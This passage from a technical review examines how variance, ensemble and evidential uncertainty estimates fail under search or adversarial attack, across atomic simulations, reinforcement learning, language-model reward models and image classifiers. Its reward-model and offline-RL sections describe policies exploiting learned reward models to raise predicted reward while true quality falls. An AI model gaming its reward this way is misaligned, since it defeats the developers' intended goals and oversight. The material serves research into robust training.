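After two rounds and 40 new structures, the share of stable ammonia simulations rose by 52 percentage points for the density score and by roughly 30 to 40 for the other methods. Only the ensemble then accurately predicted the energy barrier for turning the molecule inside out. On silica, the variance network's simulations improved steadily but never lasted more than 1 of the planned 1,000 picoseconds. The evidential network's simulations did not improve, and its search found structures with lower energies than any in the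 training data. The ensemble's simulations lasted much longer after the first round but became less stable after the second, even though its test set errors had fallen.

These stability results also depend on force accuracy, since a network with less accurate forces will fail sooner whatever its uncertainty. Before the first round of sampling, the simulations did not use the uncertainty at all. The ammonia rankings are therefore better evidence against the predicted variance than its 25% stability rate.

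### Ensembles that agree on the wrong forces

The ensemble was the most reliable method in that comparison, but other studies found that ensembles badly understate their errors on atomic structures. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained eight networks on each of several materials. For aluminium, the hottest training structures came from a temperature of 1,000 kelvin, and the hottest test structures came from a simulation at 1,500 kelvin driven by the trained network. For water and benzene, they trained on the lowest-energy structures and tested on the rest.

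They then calculated how large the errors could be as a multiple of the stated uncertainty. If the errors were Gaussian and the uncertainty correct, 90% of errors would be smaller than 1.64 times the uncertainty.

| Material | Multiple that covers 90% of errors | Multiple that covers all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | None |
| Benzene | 1.4 | 8.2 |

No multiple of the stated uncertainty covers all the errors on water, because some predicted forces had zero stated uncertainty and were still wrong. For aluminium, selecting the structures with the highest uncertainty produced almost the same mix of errors as selecting at random. Selecting by uncertainty worked somewhat better for water and benzene. The benzene ensemble used a different network design, so its better result could come from the design or from benzene being a simpler material.

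A smaller experiment suggests why the ensembles were overconfident. Kahle and Zipoli trained eight networks on ten examples to predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them. Outside the range of those examples, all eight networks erred in much the same way, so their predictions barely differed. Randomly mixing activation functions within each network made the predictions more varied and improved the uncertainty estimates. Networks that share a design can therefore share errors, and a search can exploit those errors as easily as the errors of a single network.

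Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* that adding networks to an ensemble did not stop it from underestimating its errors. They trained 30 networks on liquid silicon and tested them on eight crystal forms, two kinds of defect and a surface. The estimated uncertainty grew with the size of the ensemble until it levelled off at about 30 members, where it was between 2 and 2.5 times the value for four. The errors on some crystals were still up to about five times the uncertainty. On liquid silicon, the average correlation between the members' errors was 0.85, and training the networks on different samples of the data did not reduce it.

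Rescaling the uncertainty estimates would not fix them, because they often changed independently of the error. As the atoms around a missing atom settled into place, the estimated uncertainty changed by more than a factor of two while the error stayed at about 1 electronvolt. The ensemble also predicted that the most stable form of silicon is hexagonal diamond, rather than cubic diamond, which is the correct answer. A program that searched these crystals for the lowest predicted energy would have selected hexagonal diamond.

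### Planning with a learned model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some agents also learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use it to evaluate actions without taking them. These agents plan by searching through the model's predictions, and may settle on actions that work only in the model.

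Abbas and colleagues used the predicted variance to decide how far ahead to trust such a model. Their planner estimates the value of an action several times, from simulations of one step, two steps and so on, and averages the estimates. The weight on the estimate from h steps is proportional to

exp(−(σ₁² + … + σₕ²) / τ),

where σ₁² to σₕ² are the predicted variances along the way and τ controls how sharply uncertainty reduces the weight. Suppose τ is 0.1, as in their experiments, and the variances of three steps are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The weights are then 72%, 27% and 1%, so the third step has almost no influence.

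Abbas and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar, with models too small to predict the motion accurately. When the planner ignored the variance, the smallest models severely damaged learning. With the variance weights, the agent learned faster than one that never planned and eventually did as well. With ensemble disagreement instead, the agent did equally well at first, but its performance collapsed later in training, presumably because the small networks had converged on similar wrong predictions. As training went on, the predicted variance became more closely correlated with the error, while ensemble disagreement became less so. Combining the two gave the highest correlation throughout.

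This setting suits a predicted variance because the errors came from a model too small to fit its training data. The agent also kept acting in the real environment, so new experience could correct the model where the planner had led it into error.

Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction, because the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test its plans until training is over. MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, uses an ensemble of variance networks as its model and gives the agent a reduced reward,

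r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty u is the size of the largest variance that any member predicts.

In theory, the penalty should reflect the model's true error, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this error without knowing the true environment. A substitute is safe if it is always at least as large as the true error, but the predicted variance is not guaranteed to be.

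Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well each penalty tracks the model's true error. They used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and two kinds of test data. The first came from recordings of the same robot under different control policies. For the second, they trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty and kept the five whose rewards the model overestimated most. They replayed the states and actions from the model in the real simulator to find the true next states. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the model's error.

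| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The predicted variance still ranked errors moderately well on inputs selected by a search. On HalfCheetah, its correlation with error was much lower than on ordinary recordings, but ensemble disagreement also had a much lower correlation. The combined standard deviation, which includes both the predicted variances and the disagreement, had the highest rank correlation in all four tests. Lu, Ball and colleagues also found that successful penalties could be low far from the recorded data, because the penalties followed the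 model's error more closely than the distance from the data.

However, these policies, like a prediction attack, had learned to exploit only the predicted reward, so they had no incentive to seek out states where the variance was too low. A policy trained with the penalty does have that incentive, but the experiment did not measure the correlation for such policies. A rank correlation also can't show whether the penalty is large enough. Larger penalties, together with longer simulated plans, usually improved performance, which suggests that the usual settings were too weak.

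Later papers still treat the penalty as a weakness. According to *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), noisy estimates of the penalty cause practical problems in training. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty often lead to worse performance and weak generalisation.

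### Reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Training adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher predicted rewards, in effect searching through possible text. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the typical failure, over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and some also subtract the variance among several reward models' predictions from the reward.

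Good variance estimates could help a great deal. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives a simple example with a few options, one of which has a high but unreliable estimated reward. A strategy that ignored the variances had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for one that used them. This gain depends on the variances being informative, which is uncertain when a network has to learn them.

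Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a variance network as a reward model, using human ratings of several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence. On a standard benchmark, it was slightly less accurate than a version without a variance output, at 91.7% against 92.0% with one base model and 87.6% against 88.3% with another.

Lou and colleagues used arithmetic questions to stand in for unfamiliar inputs, because language models were known to be weak at arithmetic. The predicted variance was much larger on these questions than on familiar ones, and the outputs of three such reward models also differed more. On 2,000 held-out prompts, predictions with low uncertainty were more accurate than the rest. These results are encouraging, but the arithmetic questions tested a change of topic, whereas over-optimisation produces responses that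 the reward model scores highly, whatever the topic.

The researchers also used the variance during training. In one method, the language model learned from pairs of its own responses that the reward model had ranked. Training on all the pairs could make the language model worse, but training on only the half with lower uncertainty made it better than training with a reward model designed for that language model. In a second method, the language model learned directly from the predicted reward. Without a penalty on uncertain responses, judges preferred its answers to those of the starting model 60.2% of the time. Penalties at three thresholds all raised this figure. The most lenient threshold worked best because the stricter ones left fewer usable responses.

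Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained the variance on comparisons instead of ratings. Their network gives each response a Gaussian distribution of rewards, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

∫ sigmoid(z) · N(z; μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²) dz,

where the sigmoid function turns a difference in reward into a probability, and N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and variance. Suppose the predicted means differ by 2. With no variance, the model gives the response it ranks higher an 88% chance of being preferred. With a combined standard deviation of 2, the chance is about 78%. If people actually prefer the other response, the larger variance raises the probability of that outcome from 12% to about 22%. Training therefore increases the variance where the model ranks responses wrongly and reduces it where the ranking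 is right.

Sun and colleagues base the penalty on how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, rather than on the standard deviation itself. They measure overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat more overlap as more uncertainty. Their model's uncertainty was higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models gave similar uncertainty on all of them.

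They then trained a small language model on each reward model and compared its answers with those of GPT-4o, using another model as the judge. Before this training, the small model won 14.6% of comparisons.

| Reward model | Highest win rate | Training step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, lowest reward | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, average reward minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
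| Predicted distribution with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

Without the penalty, the new model performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from the penalty. Penalising the predicted standard deviation directly gave worse results than with the overlap. A penalty five times stronger than the best one prevented the language model from learning a stable strategy. Even the best setting only delayed the decline in quality.

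A search could also exploit the overlap measure, because it depends on the predicted mean. Suppose all the other responses have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the penalty strength of 10 that Sun and colleagues used, a new response with the same distribution overlaps completely and gets a penalty of 10. If its mean is 4, the overlap falls to 0.135 and the penalty to 1.35. Greatly overestimating a response's reward can therefore reduce its penalty. The comparison includes recent responses, so the penalty rises again as similar ones accumulate, which may have limited the effect in these experiments.

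*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model and found that the best one varied from case to case. It left out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the effects of training. Sun and colleagues and Lou and colleagues did train language models, but they tested the uncertainty estimates on existing datasets and held-out prompts. Researchers could test whether the variance rises on the responses that training favours by having people rate the responses with the highest penalised rewards at several points during training, then comparing the reward model's errors with its predicted standard deviations.

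## Trials of training methods meant to make the uncertainty robust

Researchers have tried two main ways of training networks to give reliable uncertainty estimates on inputs the usual loss doesn't cover. One trains the network to output a specified variance where there are no data. The other trains it on adversarially perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist such attacks.

### A prior for the variance

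Stirn and Knowles (2021), in *Variational Variance*, stop the variance from collapsing to zero by treating it as an unknown quantity with a prior. Their network outputs a mean μ(x) and two other numbers, α(x) and β(x). These describe a Gamma distribution q over the precision λ, which is one divided by the variance. The loss for one example is

L = −E[ln N(y; μ(x), 1/λ)] + KL(q(λ|x) ‖ p(λ)).

The first term is the usual negative log-likelihood, averaged over q, and the second term is the KL divergence between q and a prior p. The predicted variance is β/(α − 1).

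Suppose the prior is a Gamma distribution with fixed parameters a and b, and the network can choose the best α and β for each input. If the average squared error at an input is v, the loss is lowest at α = a + ½ and β = b + v/2, which gives a variance of

(2b + v) / (2a − 1).

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the predicted variance is halfway between 1 and v. A network that fits its training points exactly predicts a variance of 0.5 instead of one near zero. But where the true noise variance is 4, a network predicts only 2.5. More data doesn't weaken the prior, because every training example adds its own KL term.

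Stirn and Knowles tested several priors on the curve y = x sin x, with noise that grew with x. They trained on inputs from 0 to 10 and tested from −4 to 14. Only two priors, a fixed Gamma distribution and a fixed mixture of Gamma distributions, consistently gave a variance above the true noise outside the training range. Both also overestimated the noise in parts of the training range. They set the fixed Gamma prior using the true noise levels, which an engineer would not know. They also compared the predicted variance only with the noise, although the predicted mean can also be wrong outside the training range.

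On ten real datasets, with test examples chosen at random and so similar to the training data, the best prior was a mixture with trainable parameters, which had the highest likelihood on five. It was not one of the two cautious priors, which had reliably raised the variance away from the training data on the curve. The cautious mixture did much worse on some of the real datasets, with a log-likelihood of 4.6 on measurements of carbon nanotubes, against 14.6 for the trainable version.

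### Training on artificial unfamiliar inputs

The KL term above still applies only at training inputs. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, add it at artificial inputs as well:

1. Train the mean first, so that the later steps cannot make it worse.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, to estimate how common each kind of input is.
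3. Start from the training inputs and move them up to five steps towards where the estimated density is lower. The results are called pseudo-inputs.
4. Train the variance with the loss above, plus a KL term at each pseudo-input.

A pseudo-input has no observed value y, so only the KL term applies there, and it is lowest when the network outputs the prior. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the prior corresponds to a variance of 1. The designer chooses this variance, and in one demonstration Segonne and colleagues matched it to the highest noise in the data. The method therefore controls the variance away from the data, but the chosen variance may be only weakly related to the error. If the mean is wrong by 10 at an input where the variance is 1, the error is ten predicted standard deviations.

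The position of the pseudo-inputs matters. Segonne and colleagues measured how far the network's output on unfamiliar inputs was from the prior on two datasets. With power plant data, the average divergence was 0.655 without pseudo-inputs, 0.019 with pseudo-inputs near the training data and 0.023 with distant ones. With white wine data, the figures were 1.719, 0.072 and 0.941. Pseudo-inputs near the training data thus controlled the variance even far from that data, but distant ones were much less effective on the wine data.

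The main test used 12 regression datasets. To create a shift, the researchers sorted the examples by one feature, removed the middle third from training and tested on it, repeating this for each feature. Among the methods that have a prior on the variance, the new method came closest to that prior on 11 of the 12 shifted datasets. But it had the highest likelihood on only one, while the version without pseudo-inputs had the highest on two. The new method's variance was never the closest to the squared errors. An ordinary variance network did not come first on either measure. Segonne and colleagues accept some loss of likelihood in exchange for safer estimates, but staying close to a chosen prior is safer only if that prior sets the variance high enough.

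The method also failed badly on a small dataset about yachts. On test data with no shift, adding pseudo-inputs lowered the training objective from 1.04 to −17.6, where higher is better. Segonne and colleagues warn that the method depends on a good density estimate and that engineers cannot use it as a black box.

A gap in the training data is a favourable test, because the pseudo-inputs move towards regions with few examples, which may include the gap. The method gives no protection when the inputs stay the same but their relationship to the target changes, as with the ageing air-quality sensor. The pseudo-inputs also need not resemble attacked inputs. The method moves inputs towards lower density, whereas an attacker searches for large errors with small variances, and a rough density estimate can be as high for an attacked photograph as for the original.

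### Adapting to each new input

Slavutsky and Blei use the new example to decide how uncertain the network should be. They describe a classifier with two features, one of which hardly varies in training. That feature's weight is hard to estimate from the training data, because its effect looks the same as a constant. If a new example has a very different value for that feature, the uncertainty about its weight affects the prediction.

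Their method, called VIDS, learns a distribution over the weights of the last layer that depends on the input:

1. Train a network in the usual way and keep its feature layers.
2. Average the features of the training examples and place this average beside the features of the new input.
3. Feed both into a second network, which outputs a mean and a variance for each last-layer weight.
4. Draw several sets of weights from this distribution and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

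The second network needs examples of shifts to learn from. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small random samples from the training data. By chance, a small sample may contain mostly large houses or mostly small ones, so each sample can represent a different setting. Slavutsky and Blei report that their method is more accurate and better calibrated under shift than existing methods, on both synthetic and real data.

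Resampling can only change how often each kind of input occurs, so it adds no inputs from outside the training range. If every training house has between 50 and 200 square metres, no sample contains one with 400, and the second network has to extrapolate for such a house, just as a variance output does. In regression, VIDS also calculates its prior as if the noise variance were 1 everywhere, so it addresses uncertainty about the weights and does not make a learned noise variance more reliable.

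### Attacking the negative log-likelihood during training

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues included adversarial training as an optional step in their ensembles of variance networks. For each training example, they take one FGSM step that increases the negative log-likelihood, changing each input feature by 1% of its range. The network then trains on the sum of the losses on the original and altered inputs, with the same target for both. They describe this as a way to smooth the predicted distribution around each training example with little computation.

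The gradient shows what this attack does to a variance network. Let s be the log of the predicted variance, and let r be the squared error divided by the predicted variance. Then

∇ₓL = ½(1 − r) ∇ₓs − ((y − μ)/σ²) ∇ₓμ.

The first term pushes the variance further from the squared error, and the second pushes the mean away from y. If the errors are Gaussian and the predicted variance is correct, the squared error is smaller than the variance (r < 1) for about 68% of examples. On these examples, this training teaches the network to resist an increase in the variance. It teaches the network to resist a decrease only where the error is larger than the predicted standard deviation.

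Training on attacked copies of the inputs can still widen the intervals. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the predicted mean is correct, and an attack can push the mean 0.5 further from y without changing the predicted variance. The average squared error is 1 on the original inputs and 2.05 on the attacked ones. If the network gives both the same variance, the best value is the average of the two errors, 1.52. The table compares the coverage of the 90% intervals with and without this training.

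| Training | Variance | Coverage, original inputs | Coverage, attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs only | 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Original and attacked inputs | 1.52 | 96% | 87% |

The gain under attack comes from making the intervals 23% wider, which is wider than necessary for the original inputs. An attacker who could also lower the variance would still do more damage.

On handwritten digits, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy and likelihood more than random changes to the images did. They tested only ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, so their results support adversarial training as a way to improve an ensemble's predictions but don't show whether its uncertainty stays reliable under attack.

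### Does ordinary adversarial training protect the uncertainty?

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training also protects the uncertainty estimate, at least for classifiers, and that engineers may not need a special defence against uncertainty attacks. They measure the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce by changing an image within the attack budget.

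Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Suppose the true probability of class A for some image is z. Ordinary training leads the network to output z. In adversarial training, an attacker moves the output away from the correct class by an amount β, so the average loss when the network outputs p is

−z ln(p − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − p − β).

The loss is lowest when the network outputs p = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to one half than z is. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network outputs 0.74, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training therefore makes the network underconfident on unaltered images.

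Ledda and colleagues conclude from this that an overconfidence attack starts from a higher entropy and so has to reduce it by more. They also conclude that an underconfidence attack becomes harder, because entropy is highest at the boundary between the two classes and adversarial training makes it harder to push an image across that boundary.

The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because higher starting entropy doesn't prevent overconfidence by itself. The protection depends on adversarial training making β small. In the example, the attacker who can lower the output by 0.2 can also raise it by 0.2, from 0.74 to 0.94, which is above the true probability of 0.9. In general, the attacker can raise the output to z + 2β(1 − z), which is always above z if β is above zero.

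Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers and eight ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks. They used 150 steps of PGD to attack the entropy of the networks' predictions on 8,000 images from each dataset, with a budget of 8 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where the highest possible entropy is 2.30, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network whose gradients were too unreliable for the attack. On ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27.

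A network can have a small span and still give useless uncertainty estimates. For example, a network that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable span was 86% accurate on unaltered images, but its average confidence was about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. After an overconfidence attack, it was still underconfident by 29 points. On ImageNet, four of the eight networks became overconfident under attack, one of them by 28 points.

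Accuracy under prediction attacks was only slightly related to the span. On CIFAR-10, the network with the widest span correctly classified 64% of images under these attacks, compared with 52% for the network with the smallest reliable span.

The researchers also mixed the CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from classes the networks had not learned, and used an overconfidence attack on only the new images. Each row of the table shows how often one network gave an unfamiliar image higher entropy than a familiar one, as a percentage (chance is 50%).

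| Accuracy under prediction attacks | Average span | No attack | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.7 | 0.37 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 67.4 |
| 67.7 | 0.35 | 81.6 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| 67.3 | 0.38 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 65.5 |
| 66.6 | 0.56 | 81.8 | 74.1 | 64.2 |
| 66.1 | 0.56 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 67.6 |
| 63.9 | 0.92 | 84.0 | 58.7 | 34.8 |

Five of the six networks still did better than chance at the largest attack budget, which had been enough to completely defeat an undefended ensemble in earlier work by Ledda and colleagues. The sixth fell well below chance, even though it had looked best without an attack. Selecting a network by its accuracy and its performance on unaltered images would therefore have meant selecting the most vulnerable one.

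None of these tests compared a classifier with an undefended version of itself. The closest comparison is between two image segmentation networks, one adversarially trained and one undefended, with average spans of 0.25 and 2.64 out of a possible 3.04. The networks also had different architectures, but a gap in span this large probably comes mainly from the training.

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and that their attacks may not be the strongest possible. They also note that entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty in their experiments, because the public collection contains ordinary networks rather than Bayesian ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether adversarial training protects the disagreement within an ensemble.

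Ledda and colleagues describe a specialised defence that trains the network on images altered to make its confidence as misleading as possible. Kopetzki and colleagues had earlier tried training on uncertainty attacks, with mixed results.

### More accurate under attack, but worse at ranking errors

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) report less favourable results in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They compared several kinds of adversarial training, using the same network designs, data and attack budgets, and tested whether high entropy identified wrong predictions. Methods that were more accurate under attack were not reliably better at ranking errors above correct predictions by entropy, and some were worse.

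Standard adversarial training minimises the classification loss on attacked images. TRADES minimises the loss on clean images plus the difference between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. IKL-AT does the same but measures that difference in another way. Some methods also perturb the network's weights during training, in a direction that increases the loss, so that the network becomes robust to such changes too.

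To score the ranking, Sournac and colleagues imagine accepting the predictions with the lowest entropy first. At each stage, they count the share of all images that have been accepted and are wrong, then average this share over every stage. A lower score is better. However, the score also depends on accuracy. If a is the accuracy, e = 1 − a is the error rate, and q is the chance that a random error has higher entropy than a random correct prediction, then

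score = e²/2 + (1 − q) · a · e.

The published scores and accuracies are therefore enough to calculate q. The table does this for models trained with basic data augmentation and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks on the prediction, with a budget of 8 brightness steps. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Score, attacked | q, attacked |
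|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.1 | 51.6 | 12.3 | 98 |
| Standard with weight perturbation | 85.3 | 53.6 | 11.6 | 97 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 52.9 | 12.8 | 93 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9 | 55.9 | 11.3 | 94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 11.3 | 93 |
| Evidential (EV-AT) | 88.2 | 55.4 | 10.7 | 97 |

IKL-AT, the most accurate method under attack, was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than standard training but ranked its errors less well (its q was lower). The published score obscures this because it also improves when a method makes fewer errors. IKL-AT again had a lower q than standard training with three other kinds of data augmentation.

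With another augmentation method, TRADES with weight perturbation classified 52% of the attacked images correctly, but a system that allowed at most 5% errors among accepted predictions could accept only 26% of the images.

The values of q may still be too optimistic. For standard training, q was only 87% on clean images, so the entropy seemed to separate errors better under attack, possibly because the usual AutoAttack program returns the original image when it fails to change the label. The correct predictions may then have come from unaltered images and the wrong ones from attacked images, which would make them easier to tell apart. An attacker could also keep altering an image after the label is wrong to lower the entropy, or raise the entropy on images the network still classifies correctly.

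### Aligning the evidence on clean and attacked images

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, or EV-AT, for networks that output the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution. If S is the sum of these parameters and y is the true class, the loss is

−ln(α_y / S) + λ · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1)) + β · D(ln α(x), ln α(x′)).

The first term rewards a high average probability for the true class. The second is the usual evidential penalty on evidence for wrong classes, where α̃ leaves out the evidence for the true class. The third term is new and penalises the difference D between the log parameters on the clean image x and on an attacked image x′. During training, PGD starts from a random point near x and searches for the x′ that maximises D. The method also perturbs the weights.

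Logarithms measure relative change, so raising a parameter from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100. If no log parameter changes by more than 0.1, the total S changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%. These limits follow from algebra, but training only encourages such small changes on the images it attacks and doesn't guarantee them on new images.

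EV-AT averaged 71.8% accuracy and a score of 6.5 over clean and attacked images and four kinds of data augmentation, compared with 70.3% and 7.7 for the best previous method, TRADES with weight perturbation. EV-AT also did better than IKL-AT against PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and against attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change. In the table, EV-AT ranks errors about as well as standard adversarial training, so its advantage over that method is mainly higher accuracy. It ranks errors clearly better than IKL-AT, and this is its main advantage over IKL-AT.

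Sournac and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, with results again averaged over clean and attacked images.

| Version | Accuracy | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary classification loss instead of the evidential one | 69.6 | 7.9 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.5 | 8.2 |
| Aligns average probabilities instead of log parameters | 64.6 | 10.4 |
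| Attack on the prediction during training instead of on the evidence | 71.3 | 6.4 |

Without weight perturbation, the score was slightly worse than the 7.9 that standard adversarial training achieved with the same data augmentation, so the improvement depends on both the new loss and the weight perturbation. Attacking the evidence during training was unnecessary, since an ordinary attack on the prediction gave an even better score. This supports Ledda and colleagues' view that training against prediction attacks can also improve the uncertainty estimate.

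The test also provides little information about evidential uncertainty in particular, because the entropy used to decide which predictions to reject depends only on the average class probabilities, not on the total evidence. The good scores therefore don't show that the total evidence falls when an attack succeeds.

### Restoring the uncertainty of CLIP

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* tries to keep the total evidence as well as the probabilities stable. CLIP scores each class by the similarity c between an image's features and those of a text description, on a scale from −1 to 1. The method turns each similarity into a Dirichlet parameter,

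α = exp((c + 1)/0.07).

Earlier defences often moved an attacked image's features towards the description of the correct class, ignoring its relation to the other classes. Some also matched the class probabilities on clean and attacked images, but probabilities leave out the amount of evidence behind them. The parameters (20, 10, 10) and (2, 1, 1) both give probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The study's measure of epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the number of classes and the parameters, which gives 3/(3 + 40) = 0.07 for the first set and 3/(3 + 4) = 0.43 for the second.

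The new method fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images by matching whole Dirichlet distributions. The text encoder stays unchanged, so the model can still recognise classes outside the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, attacks often made CLIP more certain. Afterwards, its uncertainty on CIFAR-10 again increased with input difficulty under AutoAttack and another standard attack limited to one brightness step. Across 16 datasets and a collection of photographs with several labels each, the researchers report that calibration under attack was much better and accuracy on clean images was preserved.

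The uncertainty values are useful mainly for comparison, because even a similarity of zero gives a parameter of about 1.6 million. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is therefore almost zero even for an image that matches none of the descriptions. The CIFAR-10 demonstration also used attacks on the prediction. An attacker could instead raise all the similarities together, which would increase the evidence without changing the top-ranked class.

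### Different measures and different attacks

Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attack can move the entropy, while Sournac and colleagues measure whether the entropy identifies errors, so their results do not conflict. Suppose a network gives a correct prediction an entropy of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8, and no attack can change either by more than 0.01. The span of entropies an attack can reach is tiny, but the network still ranks the correct prediction as more uncertain than the wrong one. Every method in Sournac and colleagues' benchmark also uses adversarial training, so the benchmark can show which kind works best but not whether adversarial training is better than none.

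The tests also differ in difficulty. Ledda and colleagues attacked the entropy directly, but did not adapt the attack to each network. Sournac and colleagues compared the methods using AutoAttack and PGD, which do not target the uncertainty. A harder test of EV-AT would make the network misclassify an image and then lower the entropy while keeping the wrong label. The same test on CLIP would show whether the restored uncertainty survives an attacker who knows about it.

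There is much less evidence for regression. Neither Segonne and colleagues nor Stirn and Knowles tested the regression networks they trained against an attacker. The studies of uncertainty under attack used classifiers and segmentation networks, and part of their reasoning depends on the boundary between classes. Making a variance network's mean robust could still leave its variance open to attack.

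EV-AT suggests a version for variance networks, which would add the penalty

β · (s(x) − s(x′))²,

where s is the log of the predicted variance and x′ is the nearby input that changes it most. This would directly discourage small changes to the input from having large effects on the variance. But it would also discourage the variance from rising when the same change makes the prediction wrong, so the training would have to keep the mean stable too. A fair trial would compare coverage under attack with that of an ordinary variance network whose intervals were widened to the same average width.

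## Mathematical guarantees and their conditions

Testing a network against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every change to an input up to a stated size. Some certificates concern stability, meaning how much the variance can change, while other guarantees concern coverage.

A stable variance can still be wrong. Suppose a network outputs a variance of 0.01 for every input, while its errors have a standard deviation of 1. No attack can change this variance, so it would be certified as perfectly stable. Yet the network's 90% intervals extend only 0.16 either side of the prediction and contain 13% of the true values. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) defines a classifier's certificate as guaranteeing only that the predicted class stays the same, which is why a Dirichlet network's wrong predictions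 could also be certified.

### Limiting how fast the variance can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. For the log-variance s, this means

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ L · d.

If the predicted log-variance has a Lipschitz constant L of 2 and an attacker moves the input by 0.5, the log-variance changes by at most 1. The predicted variance then changes by at most a factor of e, about 2.72, and the standard deviation by at most a factor of about 1.65. If the errors are Gaussian and the 90% intervals were correct before the attack, an attack that changes only the predicted variance can reduce their coverage to about 68% at worst.

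The distance here is Euclidean, so changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 moves a photograph by a distance of 1. An attack of this size could change the variance for the invented photograph described earlier by a factor of 148. A Lipschitz constant of 2 would limit the factor to e², or about 7.4.

One way to find a Lipschitz constant for a ReLU network is to calculate the most that each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiply these figures. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 1.5 give a constant of about 58. The true constant may be much smaller, because each layer may stretch a different direction most. Designers can restrict the layers during training to keep the product small. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, note that Lipschitz methods typically need access to the network's weights and scale poorly to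 deep networks.

A verifier is a program that bounds a network's output for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. Exact verifiers are slow, and faster ones give bounds that are valid but may be too wide. For example, if a network computes u = x and v = x and outputs u − v, its output is always zero. But if x lies between 0 and 1, a verifier that bounds u and v separately can only bound the output between −1 and 1.

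This limit, like a training penalty on changes in the log-variance, is useful only if the mean is stable too. If an input change of length 0.5 increased the squared error from 1 to 100, a variance that started at 1 could rise only to 2.72. If the mean has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same change moves the prediction by at most 0.5, so an error of 1 grows to at most 1.5 and the squared error to at most 2.25.

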